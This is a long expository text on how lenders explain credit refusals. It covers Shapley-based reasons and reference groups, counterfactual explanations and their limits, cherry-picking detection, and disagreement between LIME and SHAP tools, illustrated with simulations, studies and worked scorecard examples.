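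Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, measured how much the choice between typical and similar applicants matters. Agus Sudjianto had also worked on the Wells Fargo procedure. They simulated credit records to know every applicant's true risk, which no real lender knows. Three hidden traits (financial stress, credit maturity and eagerness for new credit) produced six groups of factors. These were revolving credit (mainly cards), delinquency, age of the file, recent credit seeking, installment loans and public records. A formula then turned the factors into a probability of default. They ran the simulation five times, with 300,000 records per run, and trained a model made of many small decision trees each time.

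The lender in the simulation refused the riskiest 20% of applicants. Sudjianto and Burakov took their reference points only from applicants who had passed by no more than 0.3 in log-odds, a group of between about 2,200 and 2,560 people in each run. They compared each of 400 refused applicants per run with 50 people drawn at random from this group, and also with the 50 people in it most similar to the refused applicant. They measured similarity by counting how many of the model's trees sorted both people into the same final group. Sudjianto has developed this idea in two unpublished working manuscripts from September 2026, one on tree models and one on neural networks that use monthly credit histories.

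Switching from the random sample to the most similar applicants changed the leading reason for 32% of refused applicants. The most common change was from delinquency to revolving credit, at 11%, and another 5% moved in the opposite direction. In some of these cases, the top two reasons must have been nearly tied.

For comparison, Sudjianto and Burakov kept the reference applicants fixed and replaced the trained model with the true formula. The model and the formula gave the same leading reason for about 93% of refused applicants, so in this simulation the choice of reference group changed nearly five times as many leading reasons as the model's errors did. Model error would probably matter more in practice, because the simulation had none of the missing records or changes over time that real lenders face, which made the model unusually accurate. But a better model would not reduce the 32%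 disagreement caused by the choice of reference group.

The simulation also shows how uncertain the boundary is. The model's estimates for refused applicants were typically off by 0.23 to 0.30 in log-odds, nearly the full width of the group that had barely passed. When Sudjianto and Burakov retrained the model with two other common software packages at the same approval rate, 13% of that group failed under one package and around 20% under the other. Nair and colleagues were right to worry about relying on a single point near the boundary. Averaging over 50 people seems to help a good deal, because the retrained models still gave the same leading reason for 94 to 97% of applicants with the reference group unchanged.

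Sudjianto and Burakov use an extreme example to show the effect the switch can have. They picked this applicant because the change was the largest of its kind.

| | Applicant | Random near-passing applicants | Most similar near-passing applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card utilization | 53% | 53% | 27% |
| Accounts 30 or more days overdue | 1 | 0.58 | 1.00 |
| Accounts 90 or more days overdue | 1 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
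| Oldest account, in months | 294 | 81 | 181 |
| Share of delinquency | | +1.87 | +0.61 |
| Share of revolving credit | | −0.07 | +1.14 |
| Share of file age | | +0.40 | 0.00 |
| Total difference in log-odds | | 1.76 | 1.75 |

The people in the random sample used their cards as much as this applicant did, but only about half of them had any overdue account, so delinquency explains the refusal in this comparison. Its share is larger than the total difference because some of the applicant's other factors were better than theirs. The similar applicants had all fallen behind on payments too but still passed, and one difference was that they used about half as much of their available credit. Revolving credit is the main reason when the applicant is compared with them.

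If the lender gives two reasons, the first comparison produces delinquency and age of the file, and the second produces revolving credit and delinquency. The applicant's oldest account is more than 24 years old, so "length of credit history" would baffle them. The reason is accurate, though, because Sudjianto and Burakov built the simulation so that, among people with high utilization, those with younger files were less risky. They stress that this pattern is not evidence about real borrowers. The lender does not have to say how a factor counted, so this applicant would almost certainly conclude that the history was too short.

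Sudjianto and Burakov regard the choice between the two groups as a policy decision for the lender that can't be settled by calculation. They also calculate a quantity that doesn't depend on any reference applicant. It measures how much the log-odds of default rise when someone who already knows the rest of the file learns about one group of factors. For this applicant the figure is 2.01 for delinquency and 1.05 for revolving credit. They warn against treating this as the true ranking, because it describes what a factor reveals about default, while the notice has to explain the score that the lender's model gave.

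We also can't choose between comparisons by checking whether their advice works. When Luzio replaced the carefully chosen accepted applicant with an arbitrary one, the recommendations led to approval about as often as before. A refused applicant who copies every relevant feature of any applicant the model accepts will usually be accepted too.

Similar applicants seem the better comparison for someone who wants to know what to do next, because they show what people with the same troubles did differently. But comparing the applicant with them gives less weight to whatever they have in common. If the overdue account in this example belonged to someone else, a notice with only one reason would mention revolving credit and give the applicant no cause to look for the mistake.

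### Factors that act together

The Shapley division can hide a useful reason even when nobody disputes the reference point. Shanklin and colleagues give an example in which a short credit history and high utilization raise an applicant's log-odds by 4, but only when they occur together. Delinquency separately adds 3, and inquiries add 2.5. The Shapley division splits the joint effect equally, so history and utilization get 2 each, and a notice with two reasons will name delinquency and inquiries. Yet correcting either the history or the utilization would remove the full 4, more than correcting either factor in the notice. If the utilization figure was a mistake, the notice would give her no reason to check it.

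In this small example, the lender could avoid the problem by listing four reasons, which would cover all four factors. In a model with dozens of factors, the two factors that share a joint effect could easily both rank below fourth.

Ruth's case has a milder version of the same problem. She needed to lower her log-odds by 1.2 to reach the cut-off. Changing her utilization alone would have lowered them by 1.4 and got her the loan, but utilization received a share of 0.9. Someone who read that share as the gain from paying down her cards would wrongly conclude that paying them down would not be enough.

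A factor's share of the difference between two applicants' scores can also overstate the effect of changing that factor alone. Luzio calculates the shares by a different method, which follows the splits in the decision trees, and reports both figures for an applicant refused a home equity credit line. The share for revolving debt was 2.26, and the applicant needed to gain about 1.73 to be approved. But paying off that debt and changing nothing else would have raised the score by only 1.11, so the applicant would still have been refused.

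Shanklin and colleagues show that the obvious alternative, ranking each factor by the effect of changing that factor alone, also fails. If a model adds a penalty when either of two factors is bad, and both are bad for an applicant, changing one leaves the penalty in place because the other is enough to trigger it. Each factor then has an effect of zero, and neither appears among the reasons, even if the penalty caused the refusal. The Shapley division handles this case better because it assigns half the penalty to each factor.

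Shanklin and colleagues don't propose a rule of their own. They argue that the Shapley ranking is justified only if a principal reason means a factor with a large share of responsibility for the difference in scores, and Regulation B contains no such definition. The notice names factors without giving amounts, so there is no evident legal need for a method whose main attraction is that its amounts add up. But the law forbids leaving out a principal reason, and by that standard a method that can give zero to both causes of a refusal looks worse than one that ranks them too low.

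A lender could treat factors that interact strongly as a single group, as Nair and colleagues do with correlated factors. This would assign the whole joint effect to the pair in both of Shanklin and colleagues' examples, and put the pair at the top of the list in the first. The lender could name the reason as "short credit history combined with high card balances". The applicant would still need to know whether she has to fix only one of the two, as in the first example, or both, as in the second.

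## The proposal to explain a decision by the smallest change that would reverse it

A lender can also explain a refusal by telling the applicant about a change in her data that would have got her the loan. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed this as a general way to explain automated decisions. In their example, a bank refused a loan to an applicant with an income of £30,000 but would have approved it at £45,000.

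Wachter and colleagues gave these counterfactual explanations three aims: to help people understand a decision, give them grounds to contest it, and show them what to change to get a better result next time. The person doesn't have to understand the model, and the company doesn't have to reveal it, which helps protect trade secrets. They were writing about the GDPR, which in their view created no binding right to an explanation of an individual decision. They wanted companies to offer counterfactuals anyway to everyone who asked, including people who got the decision they wanted and people whose case a human had helped to decide. In 2025, the EU's Court of Justice suggested something similar, that a company could tell people how far different data would have changed the result.

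### Searching for the smallest change

To find a counterfactual, a program keeps the model fixed and alters the applicant. It looks for the altered data x′ that solve

min over x′, max over λ: λ (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the applicant's real data, f(x′) is the score the model gives the altered data, and y′ is the score she needed. The first term is a penalty for missing that score, and it is zero when the altered data reach it exactly. The second term, d(x, x′), is the distance between the real and altered data. The number λ sets the weight of the penalty. If λ is small, the best solution may barely change the data and leave the applicant refused, so the program raises λ and solves the problem again until the score is close enough to the target. The result is a point at the decision boundary, which the Wells Fargo researchers later considered as a reference point for attributions.

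The search can get stuck on a change that is better than any slight variation of it but is not the smallest overall. Wachter and colleagues therefore run it from several random starting points and keep the best result. The other results can serve as alternative explanations.

Usually many different changes would reach the target, and the distance then decides which of them the applicant hears about. Wachter and colleagues suggest adding up the changes in all the factors, after dividing each change by that factor's median absolute deviation (MAD):

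d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

The MAD measures how much people differ on a factor by taking the median distance of their values from the factor's median. Dividing by it makes a change count for less on factors where people vary a lot and for more where they are nearly all alike. Adding up absolute differences instead of squared ones tends to concentrate the change in a few factors, which makes the explanation shorter.

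Wachter and colleagues showed how much the distance matters with a small neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their race, their earlier grade-point average and their entrance exam score. They asked what each student would have needed for an average prediction. The answers for one white student were:

| | Grade-point average | Exam score |
|---|---|---|
| Actual data | 2.7 | 18.3 |
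| Squared differences, unscaled | 8.4 | 20.6 |
| Squared differences, scaled by each factor's spread | 2.9 | 34.1 |
| Plain differences, divided by the MAD | 2.7 | 34.9 |

All three answers are true of the same network. The first is useless because grade-point averages normally stop at around 4. The program chose it because averages differ by only a few points while exam scores differ by dozens, so without scaling, an increase of almost six grade points counted as a small change.

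The same problem arises with Daniel's scorecard, on which he scored 145 and needed 180. Either a perfect score for card utilization or 35 more points for length of history would have been enough on its own. A perfect score for payment history would have left him 5 points short, yet his notice includes payment history under two of the three comparisons described earlier.

Suppose the lender measures distance in points. If it just adds them up, every change that gains exactly 35 points ties for smallest. If it squares each factor's points before adding, the smallest change takes 10 points each from payment history, utilization and length of history, and 5 from inquiries. If it instead divides each factor's points by the MAD, changes to the factor on which applicants differ most count as smaller. With an invented MAD of 14 points for length of history, 10 for utilization and less for the other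 two, gaining 35 points from length of history is a distance of 2.5 and gaining them from utilization is a distance of 3.5, so the lender would tell Daniel that his history was too short. If those two MADs were swapped, it would tell him about his card balances instead.

### Rival criteria

Researchers have proposed several criteria for choosing among counterfactuals. Sparsity favors changing the fewest factors, and proximity favors the shortest distance. Plausibility requires the altered applicant to look like someone who could exist, while actionability requires a change that the person can actually make. Daniel could get a different answer under each:

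| Criterion | Change in Daniel's points |
|---|---|
| Sparsity | 35 more for utilization, or 35 more for length of history |
| Proximity, with squared distance | 10 more for each of payment history, utilization and length of history, and 5 more for inquiries |
| Plausibility | 12 more for payment history and 24 more for utilization, which matches the averages near the passing score |
| Actionability within a few months | 35 more for utilization |

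Sparse explanations are the easiest to remember, but to meet this one Daniel would need a perfect result on a single factor. Four small improvements might be more realistic, though for one of them he would still have to wait for his history to get longer.

Requiring plausibility guards against answers like the grade-point average of 8.4. Wachter and colleagues describe a worse version of the problem in image recognition, where researchers use nearly the same search to fool a model. They make a change that people can hardly see, and the model gives the picture an entirely different label. The altered picture is close to the original but not quite like any real picture. A counterfactual can depend on a quirk of a credit model in the same way, and an applicant who followed it would learn little about credit.

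An explanation needs to be actionable only if it is meant as advice. Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han (2020), in *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems*, describe a system that warns a man about his risk of a heart attack. Even if the system would not have warned a woman with the same data, he can't act on that. They suggest giving each change a penalty, practically infinite for changing sex, and searching for the change that moves the score most per unit of penalty, so that the man would hear about his daily habits instead.

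### Large attributions that don't affect the decision

Fernández-Loría and colleagues also use counterfactuals to criticize attributions. They define a counterfactual explanation as a set of factors that reverses the decision if the lender replaces all their values with chosen ones, but not if the lender replaces only some of them.

In one of their examples, a system has three yes-or-no factors, A, B and C, each worth 1 if present and 0 if absent. It acts whenever the following score is at least 1:

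A + B + 10AC + 10BC

For someone who has all three, the score is 22, and the Shapley values are 6 for A, 6 for B and 10 for C. Removing C can never change what the system does, even though its Shapley value makes it look like the main reason. C adds to the score only when A or B is present, and in that case the score is already at least 1 without C. The only counterfactual explanation is A and B together.

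Calculating Shapley values for the decision itself, counted as 1 or 0, instead of for the score correctly gives C a value of zero, and gives A and B 0.5 each. But the values would be the same if the system acted only when A and B were both present, even though removing either factor would then be enough to reverse the decision. An applicant therefore cannot tell from the values whether she has to fix one problem or both. The grouped reason "short credit history combined with high card balances" left the same question unanswered.

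The same thing happened with real loan records from the lending platform Lending Club. Fernández-Loría and colleagues simulated a lender that refused anyone with a default risk above 23%. For four refused applicants, loan size had the largest attribution. But one had six counterfactual explanations and another had fifteen, and only one explanation applied to both. The second applicant could get approval either by borrowing less or by showing more income. When the researchers made the cut-off 2.5 percentage points stricter, she needed to do both. When only those two factors were considered, each had an attribution of 0.5 under both cut-offs.

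The researchers say that the usual tools are designed to explain a score rather than a decision, so this is not a defect in Shapley values themselves. Their own definition also depends on a reference point, since someone has to choose the replacement values. If Daniel's lender replaces his points with the maximum for each factor, he has three explanations: utilization alone, length of history alone, and payment history with inquiries. If it uses the average of all applicants, no single factor is enough to reverse the decision, and he has two: payment history with utilization, and payment history with length of history. Payment history could not have reversed the decision alone, but it is now part of both explanations, which partly defends the notices that named it.

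### Acting on the advice

A correct counterfactual may still be bad advice. Barocas and colleagues found that such explanations rely on several assumptions, including that changing a factor corresponds to doing something in real life. This assumption fails in their example of an applicant who changed jobs to raise his income but lost his length of employment. An applicant who stays in his job and waits for a raise needs a smaller one than the lender told him, because his length of employment grows in the meantime. A short explanation may also leave out a factor that the applicant should not change. If it mentions only income and debt, she may change jobs without learning that length of employment counted.

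The distance measure causes trouble here as well. One lender's data might make a year in the same job equivalent to $5,000 of income, and another's might make it equivalent to $10,000, so the two lenders could give the same applicant different advice. Neither figure is based on how hard it would be for her to earn $5,000 more. The lender also doesn't know what else she wants. Staying in a job to qualify for a loan is poor advice for someone who needs the better health insurance another employer offers.

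Barocas and colleagues also point out that people will expect a model to stay the same, though lenders retrain their models. People will also expect further movement in the recommended direction to keep helping, but a model might favor applicants with two to four years in their job over those with five. Loans also come with different interest rates. An applicant who learns how to qualify for an expensive loan may not find out that a different change would have got her a cheap one, and the lender can choose to tell her about the loan that earns it the most.

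Several of these objections have replies. Wachter and colleagues had suggested that a lender could keep the old model for the applicant's next attempt, or promise by contract to grant the loan if she made the change within a set time. Either would solve the applicant's problem by moving the risk to the lender, which might have to lend during a recession on terms it set beforehand. They also note that a counterfactual can change several factors together, such as income and career. They defend treating factors as independent when the purpose is to find mistakes, because a wrong entry for income does not alter the entry for length of employment.

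A harder problem is that the same change can burden some people more than others. A lender could tailor its advice if it knew about the applicant's health, family and plans. But collecting all this would invade her privacy, which Barocas and colleagues regard as part of the autonomy that the advice is meant to support. They accept that she might still gain on balance, since people willingly tell their lawyers such things. But a lender, unlike a lawyer, doesn't have to act in her interest. The lender could instead offer many counterfactuals, or a tool for trying out changes, and let her choose. Companies may refuse to do this, though, because somebody with enough answers could reconstruct the model.

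In *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) propose a remedy for some of the false conclusions people draw from counterfactuals. In their example, a bank tells a 32-year-old applicant to raise her account balance from $4,000 to $14,000. She decides to earn a bit more and save $5,000 a year for two years. She assumes that a balance above $14,000 would also be enough, and that being 34 with a higher income won't affect the decision. With a complex model, either assumption can be false. Günther and colleagues prove that a counterfactual gives no reliable information about a model unless it comes with a range in which it keeps working, either around the person's present data or around the suggested data.

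An explanation card states that range. The sample card comes from a decision tree trained on German credit records, and it advises an applicant without savings to save 100 marks. It adds that saving more would also work as long as she doesn't open a checking account, that her housing and other loans make no difference, and that a change in her job or number of dependents could alter the result. Few applicants would have guessed the condition about the checking account, so the card gives her information she needs.

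The ranges are easy to find for a single decision tree because they can be read off its branches. In a larger model, the range could be so narrow that the card would have to show that the advice is nearly useless. Günther and colleagues count that as a benefit, since the applicant would not otherwise find out. But the card describes only the current model, so she would still need the lender's promise in case the model is retrained.

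### What a method cannot guarantee

Some of the properties people might want from a counterfactual are incompatible. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (Amgoud and Cooper, 2026) defines nine such properties and proves that no method can guarantee any of seven combinations of them for every model and every person.

A method cannot always give an explanation while naming only items in the person's own file and only items whose change would be certain to reverse the decision, whatever the new values were. In Daniel's case, any item in his file could have been worse, and the lender would still have refused him. So "if your card balances had been different, you would have got the loan" is not strictly true, and the lender has to say how different they needed to be.

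A method also cannot always give all refused applicants the same informative explanation, as equal treatment would require, while naming only values that none of them has. If the refused applicants between them have every possible value of every factor, any value the explanation names will already belong to at least one of them.

Amgoud and Cooper show that their properties produce five types of counterfactual, and that nearly all existing methods generate just one. This type gives new values that would reverse the decision for one person if everything else in her file stayed the same. Such values always exist if the model approves anyone, but they may not work for other people, or for her once something else changes. A stronger type gives values that would be enough whatever else was in the file, but it can require a great deal. On Daniel's scorecard, full points for payment history and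 utilization total only 165, so an applicant who got no points for the other two factors would still fail. These theorems cover all possible models, and a lender with a simple model may be able to avoid some of the conflicts.

Finding the smallest change can also take too much computation. Artelt, Olsen and Tierney (2026) reviewed the known results in *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI*. For neural networks and for models that combine many decision trees, the problem is NP-hard, which means that no known method is both fast and certain to find the answer as models grow. They also proved that approximation doesn't help in the worst case. If the factors are yes-or-no and P is not equal to NP, as almost all computer scientists believe, no fast method can guarantee a result within any fixed multiple of the best value of Wachter and colleagues' formula,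 or even within a multiple that grows exponentially with the size of the model.

Counterfactuals are still easy to find for single decision trees, simple linear models and monotonic models, in which increasing a factor never moves the score in the wrong direction. Many lenders already constrain their models this way so that they produce sensible reasons. These lenders may avoid the worst of the problem, although listing every counterfactual is hard even then. The results also provide little evidence about income, debt and other factors that vary continuously. Artelt and colleagues suggest accepting a reasonably good counterfactual instead of the best one. This seems right for an applicant who wants advice, since a change that works is useful even if a slightly smaller one exists. But a lender that uses such shortcuts can't honestly call its answer the smallest change, and an outsider will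 find it hard to tell a poor search from a deliberate choice.

### Cherry-picking

Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, studied how a company could exploit that choice. In one of their invented examples, a bank refuses a 30-year-old woman who has a temporary job and earns €25,000. Its program finds five changes that would each have reversed the decision. The one involving the fewest factors is to earn €28,000 and be a man. The nearest one, by the usual squared distance, is to earn €26,000, have a permanent job and be 31.

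If the bank's rule is to change as few factors as possible, it should give her the first answer, which reveals that her sex affected the decision. Giving her any other answer is cherry-picking, which Hinns and colleagues define as reporting an explanation that does not rank first under the criterion the company really uses. But the bank could look at the list, announce that it ranks answers by distance, and give her the second one, and it would seem to have followed its own rule. The two distances are 1.025 and 1.044, and their order depends on how the bank scales income and age.

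Hinns and colleagues then tested whether an auditor could catch a company doing this. Their imaginary company explained predictions from census data and avoided every counterfactual that changed a person's sex, marital status or family relationship. The auditor could rerun the whole procedure. When the company claimed to choose by distance, the auditor found better explanations the company had passed over. When it claimed to choose by the number of factors changed, the auditor found no better explanations in the first ten cases, and found them in only eight of 100.

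A company that excludes sensitive factors from the search for explanations is harder to catch if the auditor doesn't know the search's random starting numbers, because these change the results so much. The researchers ran the search 100 times with all factors available and 100 times with the sensitive ones excluded. In 25 of the 100 matched pairs, the restricted search changed fewer factors on average than the unrestricted one, so the company hiding the sensitive factors would have looked better. Auditors who see only the explanations have practically no chance of catching it.

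Hinns and colleagues conclude that standard, reproducible procedures are a better safeguard than trying to detect cherry-picking afterward. Publishing the code isn't enough, since a company can try several procedures privately and publish the one whose results it likes. A regulator could prevent this by setting the criterion before any company had seen its results, but it would first have to choose among sparsity, distance and other criteria.

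### Whether counterfactuals help people contest decisions

Wachter and colleagues base their case for the second of their three aims on a gap in the GDPR. People can have wrong data corrected, but in their reading a company does not have to say which data influenced a decision. Someone with thousands of entries on file would therefore have to check them all. With a counterfactual about income, they could start by checking the income data.

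Huang and Grote are more pessimistic. They argue that one counterfactual will rarely serve both to advise someone and to help them contest a decision, because evidence of discrimination usually concerns the traits that advice leaves out. A lender can also cooperate with someone who wants advice, but it is the opponent of someone who contests its decision.

They argue that people should be able to rely on any counterfactual, not only the smallest. A job applicant who would have got an interview if he were white has a complaint, even if one more year of experience would also have got him one and is the smaller change. But he has to find out that being white would have changed the decision, and the company has little reason to tell him. Wachter and colleagues warn that an explanation in which race stays the same does not show that race was irrelevant. In their law school example, the explanations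 for Black students included a change of race and those for white students did not, although all of them came from the same network. Traits may also have to be tested in combination. A model might reject a woman who is not white, and still reject her if only her race or only her sex were different, but accept her if she were a white man. The number of combinations to test grows exponentially with the number of traits.

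Other complaints depend on knowledge that the person may not have. Huang and Grote imagine a vegan whom a hospital's model rates as likely to develop chronic fatigue. The counterfactual explanation is that the model would have rated his risk lower if he ate meat. This makes sense in general because vegan diets often lack iron, but he has thalassemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave patients with too much iron. The explanation gives him a good argument against the rating only if he knows all of this.

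Counterfactuals deal with errors in the data somewhat better than Huang and Grote allow, though they would rather show people their records. Suppose the credit bureau has recorded another man's missed payments in Daniel's file. Correcting this would leave him with at most 175 points, so the mistake alone did not cause the refusal, and a list of single changes that would have got him the loan would rightly omit it. If his file instead lacked an old account, as Ruth's did, correcting his length of history could have got him approved. He would have a reason to look for the missing account if the lender mentioned both of the single changes that would have worked. Listing all such changes is easy with four factors, but with hundreds the list could be so long that nobody would read it.

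Huang and Grote propose letting people put a limited number of questions to the model, with help from a case worker who knows the law and the system. An applicant could then ask about her sex or her personality test without waiting for the company to bring it up. The number has to be limited because too many answers could expose the model or other people's data, so she might run out of questions before asking the one that mattered. Huang and Grote accept that cost or privacy may rule this out in some settings, and claim only that counterfactuals are unlikely to be enough without support of this kind.

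Wachter and colleagues would probably agree with much of this. They had already recommended giving people several varied counterfactuals and letting outside auditors request more. They also conceded that counterfactuals can't supply the statistics needed to show that a model is biased. But in their scheme the company's program normally picks which changes to report, while Huang and Grote want the person affected to choose which ones to test.

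## Explanation tools that disagree, and the tests meant to judge them

A lender can buy a tool that finds the reasons for a refusal, or download one for free. But two of these tools can give different reasons for the same refusal by the same model, and the applicant sees only the reasons from the tool the lender picked. So it matters how often the tools disagree, and whether any test can show which one to believe.

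### How LIME and SHAP work

The two best-known tools are LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2016, and SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017. Both can explain a model without access to its internal workings.

LIME builds a simple stand-in for the model that only has to be accurate near one applicant:

1. It invents many applicants by altering the real applicant's data.
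2. It runs the model on each of them and records the scores.
3. It gives each invented applicant a weight, which is larger the more they resemble the real one.
4. It fits a simple formula to the scores, usually a weighted sum of the factors.
5. It reports the coefficients of that formula as the importance of each factor.

In step 4, LIME chooses the coefficients w that minimize

Σ π(z) [f(z) − w₀ − Σ wₖzₖ]²

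where z is an invented applicant, f(z) is the model's score for her, and π(z) is her weight. LIME also reports how well the formula fits, which is a useful warning when the model bends sharply near the applicant.

SHAP calculates Shapley values, as the Wells Fargo procedure does, but it compares the refused applicant with a sample of people instead of one approved applicant. The sample usually comes from the model's training data. To calculate a score without a factor, SHAP replaces the applicant's value for that factor with values from the sample and averages the resulting scores. Its attributions therefore add up to the difference between the applicant's score and the sample's average score, whether or not the lender would approve an average person. Calculating exact Shapley values would take far too long with hundreds of factors, so the software estimates them.

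The two tools can differ even on Ruth's original scorecard, which added 10 points for each year of history and subtracted 2 for each percentage point of utilization. LIME in its simplest form would return those coefficients, 10 and −2, for every applicant. If the sample averages 12 years of history and 45% utilization, SHAP would give Ruth −90 for history and −30 for utilization. Both results are correct, but LIME measures the effect of one more year or percentage point, while SHAP measures how many points Ruth gains or loses on each factor relative to the average. LIME's ranking also depends on the units. If the bank recorded history in months, its coefficient would shrink to 0.83 and utilization would rank first. Practical versions therefore put the factors on a common scale.

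### The FinRegLab tests

The nonprofit FinRegLab worked with two Stanford business professors to test explanation tools on credit models, and published the first results in April 2022. The updated study, *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (Blattner, Stark and colleagues, 2023), covers seven companies that sell explanation software. Five of them supplied reasons for refusals, and the researchers added four free versions of LIME and SHAP, for a total of nine tools.

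The researchers trained their models on real credit bureau records. A logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of factors into a probability, and a small neural network each used 44 factors. A larger neural network and a model that combined many decision trees used all 652. They then took 3,000 applicants with a predicted probability of default above 10%, treated them as refused, and used each tool to identify four factors behind each refusal.

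Nobody knew the true reasons, so the researchers tested the tools indirectly. In the neighbor test, they looked for another applicant with nearly the same values on the four named factors. If those factors account for the refusal, the model should refuse the neighbor too. In the perturbation test, they improved the four factors where possible and measured how far the predicted probability of default fell. They also ran both tests on four factors chosen at random.

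| Model and tools | Neighbors approved | Change in default probability | Applicants approved after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complex models, four best SHAP tools | 4% | −4 points | 13% |
| Complex models, LIME tools | 28% | +1 point | 3% |
| Complex models, random factors | 33% | none | 2% |
| Logistic regression, same four SHAP tools | 9% | −7 points | 9% |
| Logistic regression, LIME tools | 18% | −12 points | 16% |
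| Logistic regression, random factors | 27% | +1 point | 2% |

On the complex models, LIME did little better than chance. Part of its poor result seems to come from an elementary mistake. Two of the three LIME tools ranked factors by the absolute size of their attributions, so a factor that had strongly helped an applicant could appear among the reasons for refusing her. Two SHAP tools did the same, and the published averages imply that the model approved about 19% of neighbors for those two. The four best SHAP tools named the factors that had raised the applicant's estimated risk the most. The mistake doesn't explain the whole gap, because the model approved 20% of neighbors for even the best LIME tool, compared with 6% for the worst of those four SHAP tools.

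On the logistic regression, SHAP did better on the neighbor test, but LIME did better on the perturbation test. Blattner and colleagues suggest that LIME improved because it approximates a model with a weighted sum, which suits this kind of model. A lender that used a logistic regression could defend either tool by citing the test that favored it.

Improving the four factors that the best tool identified got only 15% of applicants approved by the complex models. Some applicants were far from the cut-off, and in a model with hundreds of factors, each factor has little influence. A list of four reasons leaves out more of such a model than it would of a scorecard.

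The tools also disagreed with each other. On the complex models, pairs of the four best SHAP tools shared an average of 1.8 of their four factors, compared with 2.4 on the logistic regression. The LIME tools shared only 0.3 and 1.1, respectively. Blattner and colleagues say that most of the disagreement among the good tools on complex models disappears after allowing for related factors. Their figures only partly support this. Sorting the factors by the kind of information they contain, such as loan balances or severe delinquency, raised the overlap from 1.8 to about 2.3. Sorting them by type of loan raised it to 3.1, but there were only four types, so two tools could match on "credit card" even if one identified high balances and the other missed payments. The factors that the good tools identified were also more closely correlated than random pairs, though the average correlation was only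 0.45.

Changing the model also changed the reasons. The two complex models predicted default about equally well, but the factors SHAP named for them overlapped by only 30%. The models may have relied on different information, so the low overlap is not necessarily a fault in SHAP. A notice has to describe the model used to refuse the applicant, even if another model would have led to a refusal for other reasons.

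The researchers also asked companies how each applicant could get approved within a year. For the model built from decision trees, the suggested changes worked for an average of 36% of applicants. One tool reached 98%, but it suggested an average of 235 changes per person. For more than a third of the applicants refused by the complex models, a company's suggestions shared no factor with the reasons it gave for the refusal. This supports keeping the explanation of a refusal separate from advice about the next application.

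The credit bureau required the researchers to hide the names of some factors, so they could not test how lenders turn factors into the phrases on a notice. They also could not say whether any tool had found the true principal reasons, only how the tools compared with each other and with chance.

### How data scientists deal with disagreement

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) named the problem in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. They interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and financial companies, 21 of whom said they had often seen tools give conflicting explanations of the same prediction. The interviewees cared about which factors ranked highest, in what order, and whether each counted for or against the person. Nearly all of them thought it pointless to compare the numerical values, because LIME's coefficients and Shapley values measure different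 things.

Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into six measures of agreement. Suppose one tool ranks Daniel's factors in the order utilization, history, payments, inquiries, and marks all four as counting against him. Another ranks them in the order utilization, inquiries, history, payments, and marks history as counting in his favor. The first four measures below use only each tool's top three factors, and the last two use all four.

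| Measure | What it calculates | Result for Daniel |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Share of top factors that both tools name | 0.67 |
| Rank agreement | Share that both name in the same position | 0.33 |
| Sign agreement | Share that both name with the same direction | 0.33 |
| Signed rank agreement | Share with the same position and direction | 0.33 |
| Rank correlation | Correlation between the two rankings, from −1 to 1 | 0.40 |
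| Pairwise rank agreement | Share of pairs that both put in the same order | 0.67 |

Krishna and colleagues then compared LIME, a version of SHAP and four methods that measure how the score responds to tiny changes in the data. For a neural network trained on the records of criminal defendants, 10 of the 15 possible pairs of methods gave rankings that were negatively correlated for multiple defendants. Disagreement was generally stronger on German credit data, which has 20 factors instead of seven. It was also at least as strong for neural networks as for logistic regressions, which fits what FinRegLab found later.

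A second group of 25 people, from universities and companies, looked at pairs of conflicting explanations and said which they would rely on. They often chose a method for its theory or because it was newer, or chose the explanation that matched their intuition. Intuition can mislead here, because someone who expects a model to be sensible may reject the one explanation that shows it doing something strange. When the researchers asked how people settled such conflicts at work, 12 of the 14 who had faced them either used a personal rule of thumb or had no answer. The study's often-quoted figure of 86% comes from these 14 people, so it is weaker evidence than it sounds.

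*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) later proposed changing the model, by training neural networks so that explanation tools agree more about them, with a setting that controls how much. This would spare a lender some awkward choices between conflicting explanations. But two tools can agree and both be wrong, because they can share the same fault. A lender that gave up some predictive accuracy for more agreement would also be refusing different people.

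### Measures of faithfulness

Researchers have also proposed measures that score each explanation against the model. Shanklin and colleagues use three of them to show why such measures may not resolve disagreements between explanations. In the formulas, x is the person's data and s(x) is the model's score, where a higher score means more support for the decision.

Infidelity checks the numbers in an explanation. If φ is the list of attributions and I is a change that an evaluator makes to the data, then

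infidelity = average of (φ·I − [s(x) − s(x − I)])²

φ·I is the score change that the attributions predict, and the bracketed part is the actual change. Lower infidelity is better.

The other two measures check only which factors the explanation names. With R for that set of factors,

sufficiency = s(x) − s(only R kept)

comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(R removed)

An explanation does well if its sufficiency score is low, meaning the named factors produce nearly the same model score by themselves, and its comprehensiveness score is high, meaning the model's score depends on those factors. Both measures come from research on text, where an evaluator can delete a word. In credit, the evaluator has to replace a value instead, which again requires choosing a reference point.

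In an invented example, a model gives an applicant called Elena risk points for three problems in her file. Missed payments add 6, high balances add 2 and a short history adds 1. High balances and a short history add another 6 if they occur together, and the total can't exceed 10. Elena has all three problems, so she scores 10.

Tool A uses Shapley values and assigns 4.3 points to missed payments, 3.3 to balances and 2.3 to history. Tool B removes one problem at a time and reports how far the score falls, which is 1 point for missed payments, 3 for balances and 2 for history. If each tool gives only its largest reason, A gives missed payments and B gives high balances.

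| Measure | Better if | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity, removing one problem at a time | lower | 3.8 | 0 |
| Infidelity, removing all three together | lower | 0 | 16 |
| Sufficiency | lower | 4 | 8 |
| Comprehensiveness | higher | 1 | 3 |

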